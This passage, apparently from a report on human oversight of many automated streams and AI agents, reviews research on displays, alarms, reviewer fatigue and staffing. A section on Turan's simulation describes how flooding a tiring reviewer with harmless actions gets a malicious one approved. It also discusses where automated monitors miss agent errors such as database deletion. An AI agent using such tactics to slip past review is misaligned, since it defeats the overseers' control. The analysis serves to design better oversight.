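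The advantage does not extend to other questions. Albers, Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Task-Driven Evaluation of Aggregation in Time Series Visualization*, predicted how well eight designs would serve six tasks and tested the predictions online. The best design depended on the task. Height generally worked better for finding the highest or lowest value, and colour for judging an average. A colour row is therefore better for finding which agent has been running badly all morning than for finding which agent had the single worst moment.

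The display also affects which streams seem alike. Gogolou, Tsandilas and colleagues showed people a series and asked them to choose the most similar of four others (*Comparing Similarity Perception in Time Series Visualizations*). With horizon graphs, people tended to accept as similar a series in which the same pattern came slightly earlier or ran slightly faster. With line charts and colour rows, they were more willing to accept a series with the same shape at a different level. An overseer comparing today's run with a known failure could therefore reach different conclusions from the same data, depending on the display.

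None of this establishes that a colour overview saves time. Lam, Munzer and Kincaid (2007) tested that in *Overview Use in Multiple Visual Information Resolution Interfaces* by letting people scan compressed colour strips and open the full line charts behind them. People used the strips reliably only when they were looking for a simple, narrow pattern. They performed no better with either of the two arrangements that combined strips and charts than with the line charts alone. Lam and colleagues suspected that moving between two kinds of display took too much mental effort. Colour overviews may therefore not help in systems with a few dozen streams, where the full charts might fit on one screen.

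### Colour scales and colour-blind readers

People can see the order of a light-to-dark scale without a legend, but on a rainbow scale they can't easily tell whether green means more than yellow. Rainbow scales also make some small differences look like sharp boundaries, such as where yellow meets red, and make larger differences within the green range hard to see.

These faults can affect a diagnosis. In *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis* (2011), Borkin and colleagues showed 21 medical students images of arteries, coloured by the force of the blood on the artery wall, and asked them to find the stretches at risk of disease.

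| | Rainbow scale | Scale from black to red |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three-dimensional picture | 39% found | 71% found |
| Flat diagram | 62% found | 91% found |

Changing only the colours raised the share of low values the students found by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of picture. The new scale made low values especially prominent, so a scale chosen without a particular target in mind might help less.

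Neighbouring cells also change how a colour looks. A medium grey looks darker on a white background than on a black one. Ware (1988), in *Color Sequences for Univariate Maps*, found that this effect could lead people to misread a value on a grey scale by about a fifth of the whole range. In a stacked heat map, a cell with a moderately high value will therefore look worse in a row of low values than in a row of high ones. That may help someone notice a change in a quiet stream, but it makes comparing two streams by shade alone risky. Showing the number when the overseer points at a cell solves the problem for exact readings.

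About one man in 12 of northern European descent has some difficulty telling red from green, compared with about one woman in 200. In a team of 12 men of that descent, the chance that at least one is affected is about 63%. The common scheme of green for good and red for bad can fail for people with this difficulty, particularly if both colours are equally light. They can still read a scale that also runs from light to dark, or one that runs from blue to yellow. A status light can use a symbol or movement as well as colour, as on the dashboard by Long and colleagues, where a card that needs attention blinks.

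Chart experiments provide little evidence of how much colour blindness hinders readers in practice. Javed and colleagues, for example, accepted only participants who reported not being colour-blind. Their eight series colours were equally light, which prevents one series from standing out but also removes the differences in lightness that a colour-blind reader would depend on.

### Hours of brain activity on one screen

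Intensive care units provide the closest real test of how well people can read hours of activity from colours. Doctors there use an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to find seizures that have no outward signs. A specialist usually reads the raw traces in pages of about ten seconds each, so a full day fills about 8,640 pages.

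A colour spectrogram compresses these pages. Software splits the recording into short intervals and calculates the strength of the activity at each frequency. It draws each interval as a thin column, with frequency on the vertical axis and colour showing strength. A seizure often appears as a bright flame or arch. The screen usually shows one spectrogram for each side or region of the brain, stacked so that the times line up.

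In *Seizure Identification in the ICU Using Quantitative EEG Displays* (Stewart and colleagues, 2010), three specialists looked for seizures in 27 recordings without seeing the raw traces. They found a median of 83% of the seizures with spectrograms and 82% with a simpler display that shows only the amplitude of the activity, so colour and frequency added almost nothing. False alarms were rare, at one every 17 to 20 hours.

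For individual recordings, however, the hit rate ranged from 0% to 100%. The specialists tended to miss seizures that were short, weak or confined to a small part of the brain, as one would expect from the way the display is built. If a screen 1,000 pixels wide shows one hour, a 20-second seizure is about six pixels wide, and if it shows eight hours, the seizure is less than one pixel wide. A seizure in a small area also fades when the software averages it with readings from quieter electrodes nearby. Because the same kind of seizure tends to recur in the same patient, specialists could miss every seizure in some patients even with a median hit rate of 83%.

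A later study with harder comparisons, *Sensitivity of Quantitative EEG for Seizure Identification in the Intensive Care Unit* (Haider et al., 2016), found worse results. It used six-hour stretches of EEG from 15 patients. Nine specialists read the raw traces to establish where the seizures were, and nine others used summary displays, with or without the raw traces.

| | Summary displays only | Summary displays and raw traces | Raw traces only |
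|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seizures found | 51–67% | 63–68% | Used as the standard |
| False alarms per hour | 1 | 0.5 | Used as the standard |
| Median reading time | 6 min | 14.5 min | 19 min |

A specialist using only summary displays reviewed six hours of recording in a third of the time, but missed at least a third of the seizures. Access to the raw traces halved the false alarms, because specialists could check whether a bright patch was a seizure. It helped less with the misses, presumably because specialists had no reason to open the raw trace when the display showed nothing unusual. The study used readings of the raw traces as the correct answers, so it does not show how many seizures a single specialist would miss when reading those traces.

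The false-alarm rate in this study was nearly 20 times as high as in the one by Stewart and colleagues. The two studies used different patients and displays, and some of Haider's recordings contained rhythmic patterns that resemble seizures. A false-alarm rate measured in one hospital may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another.

Nurses are at the bedside all day, while specialists may see a recording only once or twice. Swisher and colleagues (2015) showed 180 one-hour panels of summary displays from 45 patients to five specialists, seven EEG technologists and five intensive care nurses, again without the raw traces. The nurses and the specialists each found seizures in 87% of the panels that contained them and reported seizures in 39% of the panels without any. For the technologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

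The formula for sensitivity gives a d′ of about 1.4 for the nurses and specialists and 1.7 for the technologists. The technologists' lower hit rate thus seems to reflect greater reluctance to report a seizure rather than less ability to detect one, although with so few readers the difference in d′ could be due to chance. People without specialist training can learn to read such a display. However, if one hour in ten contained a seizure, a nurse reviewing 100 hours would correctly report about 9 hours and wrongly report about 35, a precision of 20%. A specialist would then have to check those 44 hours to confirm the 9, which still saves more than half of the reading.

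### Grouping and ordering the streams

The order of the rows is arbitrary unless the designer gives it a meaning. Gregg's grids ordered the rows by processor ID number, which may be unrelated to how the processors work together. If two agents disrupt each other's work, their rows may change colour at the same time, but an overseer is less likely to notice this when 20 other rows lie between them.

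In each of the three most relevant experiments on grouping, 36 students searched a wall of 27 still pictures from police cameras in a Scottish city. They saw one picture briefly, then found it on the wall and reported whether it had a small T or L in its corner. The pictures were either arranged randomly or grouped by type into three blocks, such as shopping areas, quiet roads and busy roads.

In the first experiment, nobody told the students about the blocks, and grouping made them faster only when narrow gaps separated the pictures. In the second, the students knew where each block was, and the gaps no longer made a significant difference. The students took 2.85 seconds on average with grouping and 3.05 without. Saving a fifth of a second is a small benefit, although it is useful to an operator who has to find a camera hundreds of times a day.

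Crime is not evenly spread, so in the third experiment 70% of the targets came from one block, 20% from another and 10% from the last. Grouping helped students find the common targets but made no significant difference for the rare ones. However, the estimate for the rarest targets is weak because each student searched for only six of them in a set of 60.

There is less evidence for arranging pictures by location, although control-room guidelines recommend it. Earlier experiments with small sets of pictures found no improvement in how accurately or quickly people followed suspects or spotted suspicious behaviour. Those sets may have been too small for layout to matter, and following a suspect is a different task from finding a picture. One of the experiments also found that people worked more efficiently with a changed layout, so the evidence against arranging pictures by location is not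 conclusive.

Unlike the students, who always knew which of the 27 pictures they were looking for, an overseer watching for trouble does not know in advance which process to look for. Grouping could even do harm if it leads people to neglect a whole block that is usually quiet. Hodgetts and colleagues (2018) found that people who favoured some camera scenes missed more incidents than people who watched them all equally.

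Another option is to sort the streams by risk, with the worst at the top. This brings urgent cases to the overseer's attention, but the rows have to move as the scores change. In the camera experiments, the pictures stayed in the same places throughout each set of searches, and students became faster as the set went on. People watching a display that re-sorts itself can't learn where things are. A designer can keep the rows in a fixed order, with gaps between the groups, and put a short list of the highest scores beside them.

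Larger blocks of colour are also easier to find. In search experiments with coloured marks, adding marks hardly slowed people down if marks of the same colour were grouped together, but did slow them down if the colours were scattered. People were slowest with the smallest marks. A long-lasting problem darkens neighbouring cells in one row of a stacked heat map, forming a block. A brief problem darkens only one small cell, so it is harder to find even when the reduction rule has preserved it.

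### Displays that change while people watch

Most of these experiments used still pictures, but an overseer's display keeps changing. *Human Factors in Streaming Data Analysis* (Dasgupta, Arendt and colleagues, 2018) reviews displays for live data and distinguishes them by how they treat time. Some update a picture in place, like a status light, so the viewer has to remember the earlier state. Others lay time out across the screen, so the past stays visible. A stacked heat map does this, so an overseer who looks away for ten minutes can still see what happened. This is its main advantage over a wall of status lights, which doesn't show whether a light turned red and then green again in the meantime.

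The map eventually has to discard old data. A common method is a sliding window, in which new cells appear on the right, the picture shifts left, and the oldest cells disappear. Some designs described by Dasgupta and colleagues instead give older data less and less space. With a sliding window, a problem that began before the left edge looks as if it had always been there, and a slow drift may be invisible because every cell on screen is already slightly dark.

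Shifting the whole heat map at once can also mask the appearance of a new dark cell, much as a blank screen masks changes in experiments on change blindness. Many patient monitors avoid this by keeping the old trace still and replacing it with new data behind a gap that sweeps across the screen. A heat map updated this way would keep every cell still except those in the newest column.

The newest cell is harder to draw because its ten-minute bin is still filling. If the software waits until the bin is complete, a spike in the first minute appears nine minutes late. If it updates the average with each reading, a cell that starts with a reading of 0.9 is dark at first and fades as normal readings arrive, so whether the overseer notices the spike depends on when they look. Showing the maximum so far avoids both problems because the cell darkens immediately and stays dark.

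Chart experiments can't show how well people would watch such a display for a whole shift. Javed and colleagues' participants answered 216 questions in at most two hours, or about one every 33 seconds, and every question had an answer on the screen. They had no other work and never had to decide whether anything was wrong, so the experiment didn't measure false alarms or missed problems. Someone who glances at a heat map between reviews of agents' code faces rare problems and competing tasks, both of which made people miss more in the laboratory. The EEG studies come closer, since their readers had to decide whether a seizure had occurred, but they too read finished recordings.

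People returning to a live display after an interruption may catch up better with words than with pictures. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), St. John, Smallman and Manes had people watch a simulated airspace and occasionally interrupted them. People caught up better with a table of recent changes than with a fast replay of what they had missed. With the replay, they had to watch everything again and pick out the important changes themselves, which the table had already done for them. The equivalent for a heat map would be a short list of the rows that have changed since the overseer last looked, with each entry linked to its cells.

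## Alerts and the rationing of human review

A heat map shows every stream, and the overseer has to find the problems. With alerts, software selects what the overseer looks at, and people may never see most of what the machines do. How well alerts work depends on the software's errors and on how people react to them.

### Warnings about robots that stray

Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me What's Wrong*, tested warnings on 21 people, mostly students, who watched three or six simulated robots move back and forth across a map. Every five seconds the software sent a robot off its planned path, and the person had six seconds to steer it back before it corrected itself or stopped. A list beside the map gave each robot's status, and in half of the sessions an orange icon appeared there when a robot strayed. In the other sessions, people had to spot the deviation on the map.

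With six robots, warnings cut the median number of stops from two to zero and reaction times by about two seconds. With three robots, warnings cut reaction times by about one second but made no significant difference to the number of stops. People who had warnings did about as well with six robots as with three. However, the total number of times robots strayed was the same in both cases, so people supervising six robots had more places to watch but the same number of problems to fix.

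More than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back and no longer to watch them. Some felt they had lost track of the other robots. This did no harm in the experiment, because the software caused every deviation and so reported all of them. With a less reliable warning system, people who watched only the list of warnings would probably have overlooked the robots it left out.

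Participants also rated the robots as more capable when there were six, although all of them followed the same rules. The same number of deviations was spread over more robots, so each one strayed less often. Someone overseeing many agents could overestimate them for the same reason.

### Software that chooses where to look

Software can also tell the overseer which machine to deal with next. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) tested this with simulated robots that fetched tokens from a maze. The score was the number of tokens collected in eight minutes minus the number of robots still in the maze at the end. In a first study with 16 people, scores were highest with four to six robots. With eight, people tended to send in more robots than they could get out in time.

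Crandall and colleagues used the data to build a simulation and searched for the best order for attending to the robots. The simulation predicted that people with eight robots would score nearly three points more if they followed this order. Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots in three ways: choosing robots themselves, choosing with the software's suggestions highlighted, and pressing a "Next" button that took them to a robot the software had picked.

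Scores did not differ significantly, though the average was lowest when the software picked the robot. When it did, people spent 1.6 seconds longer on each interaction than when they chose for themselves, partly because they had to work out what the robot was doing. The simulation had assumed that interaction times would stay the same. A computer upgrade had also made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for one task from 20 seconds to 15 and made the original predictions wrong.

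Eight of the 12 people liked the highlighted suggestions best, and eight liked the "Next" button least, although they reported a lower workload with it. Several said the suggestions had pointed them to robots they might otherwise have missed. Crandall and colleagues conclude that such software should guide people's attention without dictating it. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from either method. However, in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues also describe experiments in which guidance towards a better order failed to improve results, and they suggest that people had difficulty following it.

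A queue of alerts is a simpler way to direct attention, but it can leave problems out. Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018, *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*) had 48 students use six robots to search a simulated building for victims, and repair the robots when they broke down. Some students saw the status of every robot. Others saw one failure at a time, starting with the quickest to repair, and had to deal with each before seeing the next. The software reported either 90% or 50% of the failures.

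An earlier paper by Chien, Lewis and colleagues, *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (2012), compared the same displays and reliability levels. People performed equally well with either display. They resolved failures more successfully when the software reported 90% of them, but the more frequent alerts increased their workload.

Doing the quickest repair first gets machines running again sooner. If three alerts need one, three and eight minutes of work, the average time until a repair is finished is 5.7 minutes in that order and 10.3 minutes in the reverse order. But the rule ignores how serious each problem is. If the eight-minute alert concerns an agent that has begun deleting a database, the overseer should handle it first.

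### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that nothing is wrong when it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while checking whether a gauge had left its safe range, which counted as a failure. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and it failed in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and one had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students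 knew beforehand which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Sensitivity to failures (d′) | Response time when the alarm was right |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 s |
| 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 s |
| 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.37 s |

Students whose alarm missed failures still responded at once when it sounded. They kept watching the gauge and caught 95% of the failures the alarm missed, though their work with the joystick suffered somewhat. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took more than four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as those with the perfect alarm, and they still accepted 35% of the false alarms. They were also less sensitive to failures than students with no alarm.

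False alarms also reduced reliance. This group's alarm never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent. Even then, they did worse with the joystick than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that false alarms are so noticeable that people stop trusting the alarm altogether. An earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked pilots' eyes and found that frequent false alarms drew their attention to the gauges and away from other work.

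Wickens and Colcombe (2007) conclude in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that designers can justify some extra false alerts to avoid misses. They had student pilots do a tracking task while an imperfect alert warned them of nearby aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less with the alerts but did better at tracking. The right balance between false alerts and misses probably depends on how hard an alert is to check. Glancing at a traffic display takes much less effort than working out whether a coding agent has misread its instructions.

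The false-alarm group's alarm in the gauge experiment was still fairly precise, since 40 of its 72 alerts were correct. When precision is lower, people may ignore most alerts. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about nine in ten people respond to alarms roughly as often as the alarms are true. In a 2006 review of drug-safety alerts, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those overrides may have been correct, because an alert can be accurate and still not matter for the patient. But people who are used to dismissing alerts can dismiss an important one by mistake, a problem known as alert fatigue.

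### Forty agents and one real problem an hour

Suppose 40 agents take 2,000 actions an hour, one of which is a real problem. An automated monitor checks them with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each hour it raises

1 × 0.90 + 1,999 × 0.01 = 20.9 alerts,

of which 0.9 are correct. Precision is 0.9/20.9, or about 4%. If the overseer needs three minutes to check each alert, an hour's alerts take 63 minutes. The overseer falls behind even without doing any other work, and irregular arrivals add queueing delays. To stay below the 70% utilisation threshold, the overseer could supervise about 26 such agents.

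If the monitor's scores follow normal curves of equal spread, its d′ is about 3.6, and other alert thresholds would give these results:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Alerts per hour | Precision | Checking time per hour | Problems caught in 60 minutes of checking |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 70% | 2.7 | 26% | 8 min | 70% |
| 1% | 90% | 20.9 | 4% | 63 min | 86% |
| 3% | 96% | 60.9 | 1.6% | 183 min | 31% |

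The last column assumes that the overseer judges every checked alert correctly and, when there isn't time to check them all, chooses at random which to skip. The monitor flags the most problems at its most sensitive setting, but the overseer has time to check only a third of the alerts and catches the fewest problems. The middle setting lets the overseer catch 16 more problems in every 100 than the strictest one, but even this setting takes all of the overseer's time.

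A better monitor would help more than a different threshold. For half its alerts to be correct at a 90% hit rate, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.045%, or one false alert in 2,200 harmless actions. Shorter checks would also help. If each alert showed the command, the files it would affect and the agent's instructions, so that a check took one minute, the middle setting would need 21 minutes of review an hour.

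### Alerts that state a likelihood

An alert can also show how likely it is to be right, which helps an overseer decide which ones to check. Suppose the monitor in the example marks an alert as "probable" if it passes the strictest threshold and "possible" if it passes only the middle one. Each hour it would raise 2.7 probable alerts, of which 26% are real, and about 18 possible ones, of which 1% are real. An overseer with ten spare minutes could check all the probable alerts and find 70% of the problems. If the alerts were all marked the same, an overseer checking them in random order for ten minutes would find about 14%.

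In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people do a tracking task while deciding whether a set of numbers contained a signal. An alarm indicated, by colour or speech, how likely a signal was. This information helped people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their load. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared a likelihood alarm with an ordinary one and found that people trusted the likelihood alarm more, complied with it more, and did better with it at both the alarm task and a second task.

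Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit when they gave pilots three levels of alert instead of two. An extra level helps only if it separates likely problems from unlikely ones and people treat the levels differently. It can do harm if the likelihoods are wrong. If the monitor consistently scores one kind of problem too low, an overseer who never checks "possible" alerts would miss that whole kind.

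### A reviewer who tires

The table assumes that the overseer judges the last alert of the day as accurately as the first. Turan (2026) drops this assumption in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, which simulates a person who approves or rejects coding agents' actions. An automated monitor gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest are escalated, meaning they are sent to the person for a decision.

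Turan assumes that the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity, and then gets steadily worse. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. By the 45th review the chance of catching one has fallen to 60%, and from the 65th onwards it is 20%. The reviewer never recovers, because the equation has no term for rest.

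Turan applied this equation to 125 actions, deliberately including many hard cases, such as disguised commands to delete files and harmless commands that look alarming. He labelled the actions himself, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. A language model scored the actions that simple rules could not settle. He then varied the threshold in a simulation and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the monitor let them pass or because the tired reviewer approved them.

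| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that got through at that rate | Dangerous actions that got through if everything was escalated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the software escalates nothing, every dangerous action gets through. The first escalations go to a fresh reviewer, who stops the dangerous ones, so safety rises. As the threshold falls, the software adds lower-scoring actions, which are less likely to be dangerous, and each one tires the reviewer further. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, one harmless action near the front of a long queue moves 40 later actions one place further into the decline, and the reviewer's reliability on each falls by two percentage points. If two-thirds of those 40 are dangerous, as in Turan's set, about 0.5 more dangerous actions get through on average.

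Turan points out that the rise and fall therefore follows from the assumed equation. He did not measure fatigue. He also notes that real reviewers make mistakes when fresh, which the equation ignores. A reviewer who took breaks would do better than the equation predicts. Sorting the queue by risk would also help, because the reviewer would see most of the dangerous actions before tiring. However, agents waiting for approval would wait longer.

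Turan did measure how the software scored and labelled the actions. On this difficult set, the monitor had to escalate nearly all the safe actions to avoid letting any dangerous ones through. A stronger language model did only slightly better. Turan also had a language model label the actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about rules. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The pragmatic role labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe.

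This moderate agreement is between versions of a language model, so human reviewers might agree more or less. But it suggests that some of the monitor's apparent errors depend on whose judgement counts as correct. An organisation that wants consistent decisions would have to settle questions such as whether an agent may install a new software package without asking.

Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's set were also dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. Applying his equation to the 40 agents, where problems are rarer, gives a similar result. Over an eight-hour shift, the monitor's middle setting raises about 167 alerts. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 alerts would judge them with an average reliability of 41%, so the monitor and reviewer together would catch about 37% of the problems. The strictest setting raises about 22 alerts, all within the reviewer's capacity, and they would catch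 70%. If people tire anything like this, the strictest setting is clearly better, although the middle one came out ahead in the calculation without fatigue.

Hospital records provide some evidence about real people. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to electronic alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But the researchers found no sign that clinicians became less responsive to a new alert over time. Too many alerts can therefore make people less responsive, but the records do not support Turan's curve. Removing repeated alerts may help more than limiting the total number.

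An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. Turan simulated someone who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the software escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack only began to work at about 100 harmless actions. With enough harmless actions, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time at either escalation rate, because the reviewer's reliability in the equation cannot fall below 20%.

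Some proposals treat the reviewer's attention as limited. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a 2026 proposal for legal controls on AI agents, has the organisation set the escalation rate in advance. If too many cases arrive, the agent's permissions narrow or a second person has to approve its actions. The system records who approved each action, but it cannot ensure that the person thought about it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less often over time, and moving people between tasks to prevent fatigue. Less disagreement could mean that reviewers have become less careful or that the agent has improved, and an organisation would need some cases with known answers to tell which.

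### Problems that raise no alert

An overseer who sees only alerts cannot catch a problem that the monitor does not detect, such as an agent editing the wrong project with ordinary commands. Raising the alert threshold makes this worse, and so does complacency about a monitor that usually works. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues found in 2004 that people who read mammograms with detection software caught fewer of the cancers the software had failed to mark than people who read them without it.

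Such errors can have causes other than laziness or excessive trust. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue that "over-reliance" covers several mechanisms and that training aimed at only one of them may not help. For example, an overseer may examine an ambiguous action carefully but still treat the absence of an alert as evidence that it is safe. Telling that person to pay more attention would not correct the mistake.

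Defenders of filtering reply that people can check a random sample of the unflagged actions and estimate how many problems the monitor misses. If 2% of unflagged actions contain a kind of problem the monitor does not recognise, 150 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one. At three minutes each, the checks take seven and a half hours. Unlike a test built from known problems, a random sample can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for.

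Random checks work badly when missed problems are rare. In a 40-hour week, the 40 agents in the example take 80,000 actions, and the monitor at its middle setting misses four of the 40 real problems, leaving them among about 79,000 unflagged actions. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, someone would have to check about 42,000 actions, which would take more than 2,000 hours. Even if 300 random checks found nothing, as many as 1% of the unflagged actions, or about 790, could still plausibly have problems.

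Checking more of the actions that could do serious damage makes better use of the time. Suppose 400 of the unflagged actions delete data or change permissions, and three of the four missed problems are among them. Checking 100 of these at random takes five hours and has a 58% chance of finding at least one problem. The chance would be about 0.5% if the 100 checks were spread over all the unflagged actions. Finding one problem in the 100 gives an estimate of four in all 400, though an estimate based on so few cases is very uncertain. The overseer still has to sample some of the other actions, or nobody will discover that some actions thought to be harmless can cause damage.

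These figures assume that the reviewer recognises a problem on seeing it. A reviewer who recognises only half of the problems would underestimate the number of unflagged problems by half. The low-prevalence effect makes reviewers more likely to overlook problems, because nearly every action they check is harmless. Airport screening systems address a similar difficulty by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Planting known faults among the unflagged actions would likewise show how many a reviewer catches, at least for the kinds of fault planted.

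A second automated monitor can check every action, including those the first did not flag, while taking little human time. The overlap between their findings gives another estimate of how many problems were missed. If one monitor finds 36 real problems, the other finds 30, and 27 appear in both lists, the estimated total is 36 × 30/27 = 40. Together they have found 39 different problems, so about one remains. This calculation assumes that the monitors miss problems independently. Two monitors based on similar language models will probably miss some of the same problems, which will make the estimate too low.

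## How many streams people supervise in working operations

Employers have to decide how many streams to give each person, even if nobody has measured how many problems their staff would miss. Assignments range from a few streams per person to more than a hundred, but the work differs. A hospital technician watches heart signals continuously, while a robotaxi company's remote staff wait for a car to send a help request and then handle only that car.

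### Camera rooms

Gill and Spriggs (2005) studied 14 camera control rooms and found at least 20 cameras per operator in every one. Some video walls showed as many as 175 feeds at once. Design guidelines recommend no more than 16 feeds per person, but a city with 2,000 cameras would need 125 operators on duty day and night to stay within that limit.

An operator who cycled through 20 feeds, watching each for three seconds, would leave each one unwatched for 57 seconds of every minute. In practice, operators do not cycle through feeds like this. They spend part of their time answering requests, such as when police radio to ask about a suspect or a street. The caller has then already noticed the trouble, and the operator only has to find the right picture. Even this can be slow, because many control rooms put the pictures from new cameras wherever the video wall had space.

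Operators who look for trouble on their own initiative favour the feeds where they expect it, as did the two police operators whom Stainer and colleagues studied. This is sensible because attention is limited and crime is concentrated. Sherman and colleagues found in 1989 that 3% of the addresses in Minneapolis accounted for half of the calls that police responded to. If trouble were distributed the same way across 100 cameras, an operator could cover half of it by watching three of them.

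The other half would go unseen unless someone reported it. The operator's records could also make the habit look better than it is, because someone who watches only the known trouble spots will record most incidents there.

### One hospital group's monitoring unit

In March 2014 the Cleveland Clinic, a US hospital group, began monitoring patients outside intensive care from an off-site centre. Each technician continuously watched the heart signals of up to 48 patients and told the ward's nurses of any trouble. Lead technicians supervised on site. Medical Xpress' *Study examines use of off-site monitoring of cardiac telemetry and clinical outcomes* (2016) gives the main figures from the first 13 months, which Cantillon and colleagues published in a medical journal.

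| First 13 months | Number |
|---|---:|
| Patients with orders for heart monitoring | 99,048 |
| Notifications from the unit | 410,534 |
| Patients for whom staff called the emergency team | 3,243 |
| Of these, patients whose heart rhythm or rate changed in the hour before the call | 979 |
| Changes that the unit detected and correctly reported | 772 (79%) |

The 79% covers only emergencies in which someone called the team, so it isn't a true hit rate. Neither number includes dangerous heart rhythms that recovered without anyone noticing. Nurses shared responsibility for monitoring, so they may have caught some of the 207 changes that the unit missed or misreported.

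The 61 nursing units received about 1,000 notifications a day between them, or 17 each. These figures aren't enough to calculate the notifications' precision, but there is partial evidence for the most urgent warnings. Technicians called the emergency team directly for 105 patients, and 27 of those patients (26%) went on to have a cardiac arrest. Some of the other 78 may have avoided an arrest because the team arrived in time, so their warnings were not necessarily false alarms.

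Doctors restored circulation in 25 of the 27. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* compares this 93% with a national survival rate of about 24% for in-hospital cardiac arrests. The comparison is unfair because a patient whose circulation returns can still die later, and all 27 had advance warning.

The Cleveland result is compatible with the simulated trial by Segall and colleagues, in which people watching 48 patients missed the 20-second goal more often than people watching fewer. The trial timed each response, whereas the 79% in Cleveland is based on correct reports with no 20-second limit. A report made two minutes after a change would have missed the trial's goal but could still have counted as correct in Cleveland.

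The hospitals had 126 cardiac arrests in the 13 months before the unit opened and 122 in the 13 months after. If arrests occur independently and at random, these counts are compatible with anything from a 25% fall in the underlying rate to a 24% rise. The counts therefore can't rule out that the unit caused or prevented a substantial number of arrests.

The hospitals also changed several things at once. They introduced standard criteria for who needed monitoring, which reduced the number of monitored patients by an average of 15.5% a week. Cantillon told Cleveland Clinic that removing low-risk patients let staff concentrate on the ones who needed attention. That benefit may have masked any harm from the high number of patients per technician. The new unit also worked closely with the emergency teams, which could have saved patients regardless of how many each technician watched. Cardiovascular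 Business notes that the researchers listed the lack of a randomised or crossover design as a limitation.

The study did not compare 48 with 24 or 36, so it does not show whether 48 is a safe number. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning each month to one of two staffing levels and keeping everything else the same. Arrests would be a poor measure because they are too infrequent. At the Cleveland rate of about 116 a year, it would take nearly four years at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise. Response times would give an answer sooner because one can be recorded for every serious alarm.

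The clinic has since reported that the share of correct notifications had risen to 84% and that it was testing software to let fewer technicians monitor more patients.

### Robotaxis that ask for help

In February 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent, although some of the fleet will be parked or charging at any moment.

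Remote agents respond to requests from driverless cars instead of watching them. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other companies, including Waymo, described their remote assistance in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. When a Waymo car finds a situation ambiguous, it sends a request, and software assigns the request to a free agent with the right certification. The agent might suggest a path around an obstacle or check whether a passenger has left the car dirty. The car's software then determines whether to use the advice, and the agent becomes available for another request, usually within seconds. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

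A commentary on Human Progress infers from the 70 agents that Waymo's cars handle the vast majority of driving situations without human input. The staffing figure alone does not establish this. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, and 70 agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of attention a week, so each agent-hour covers about 340 miles. If agents spend 70% of their time on requests, they could keep up with these rates:

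| Average time per request | Requests per agent per hour | Distance between requests |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 seconds | 252 | 1.3 miles |
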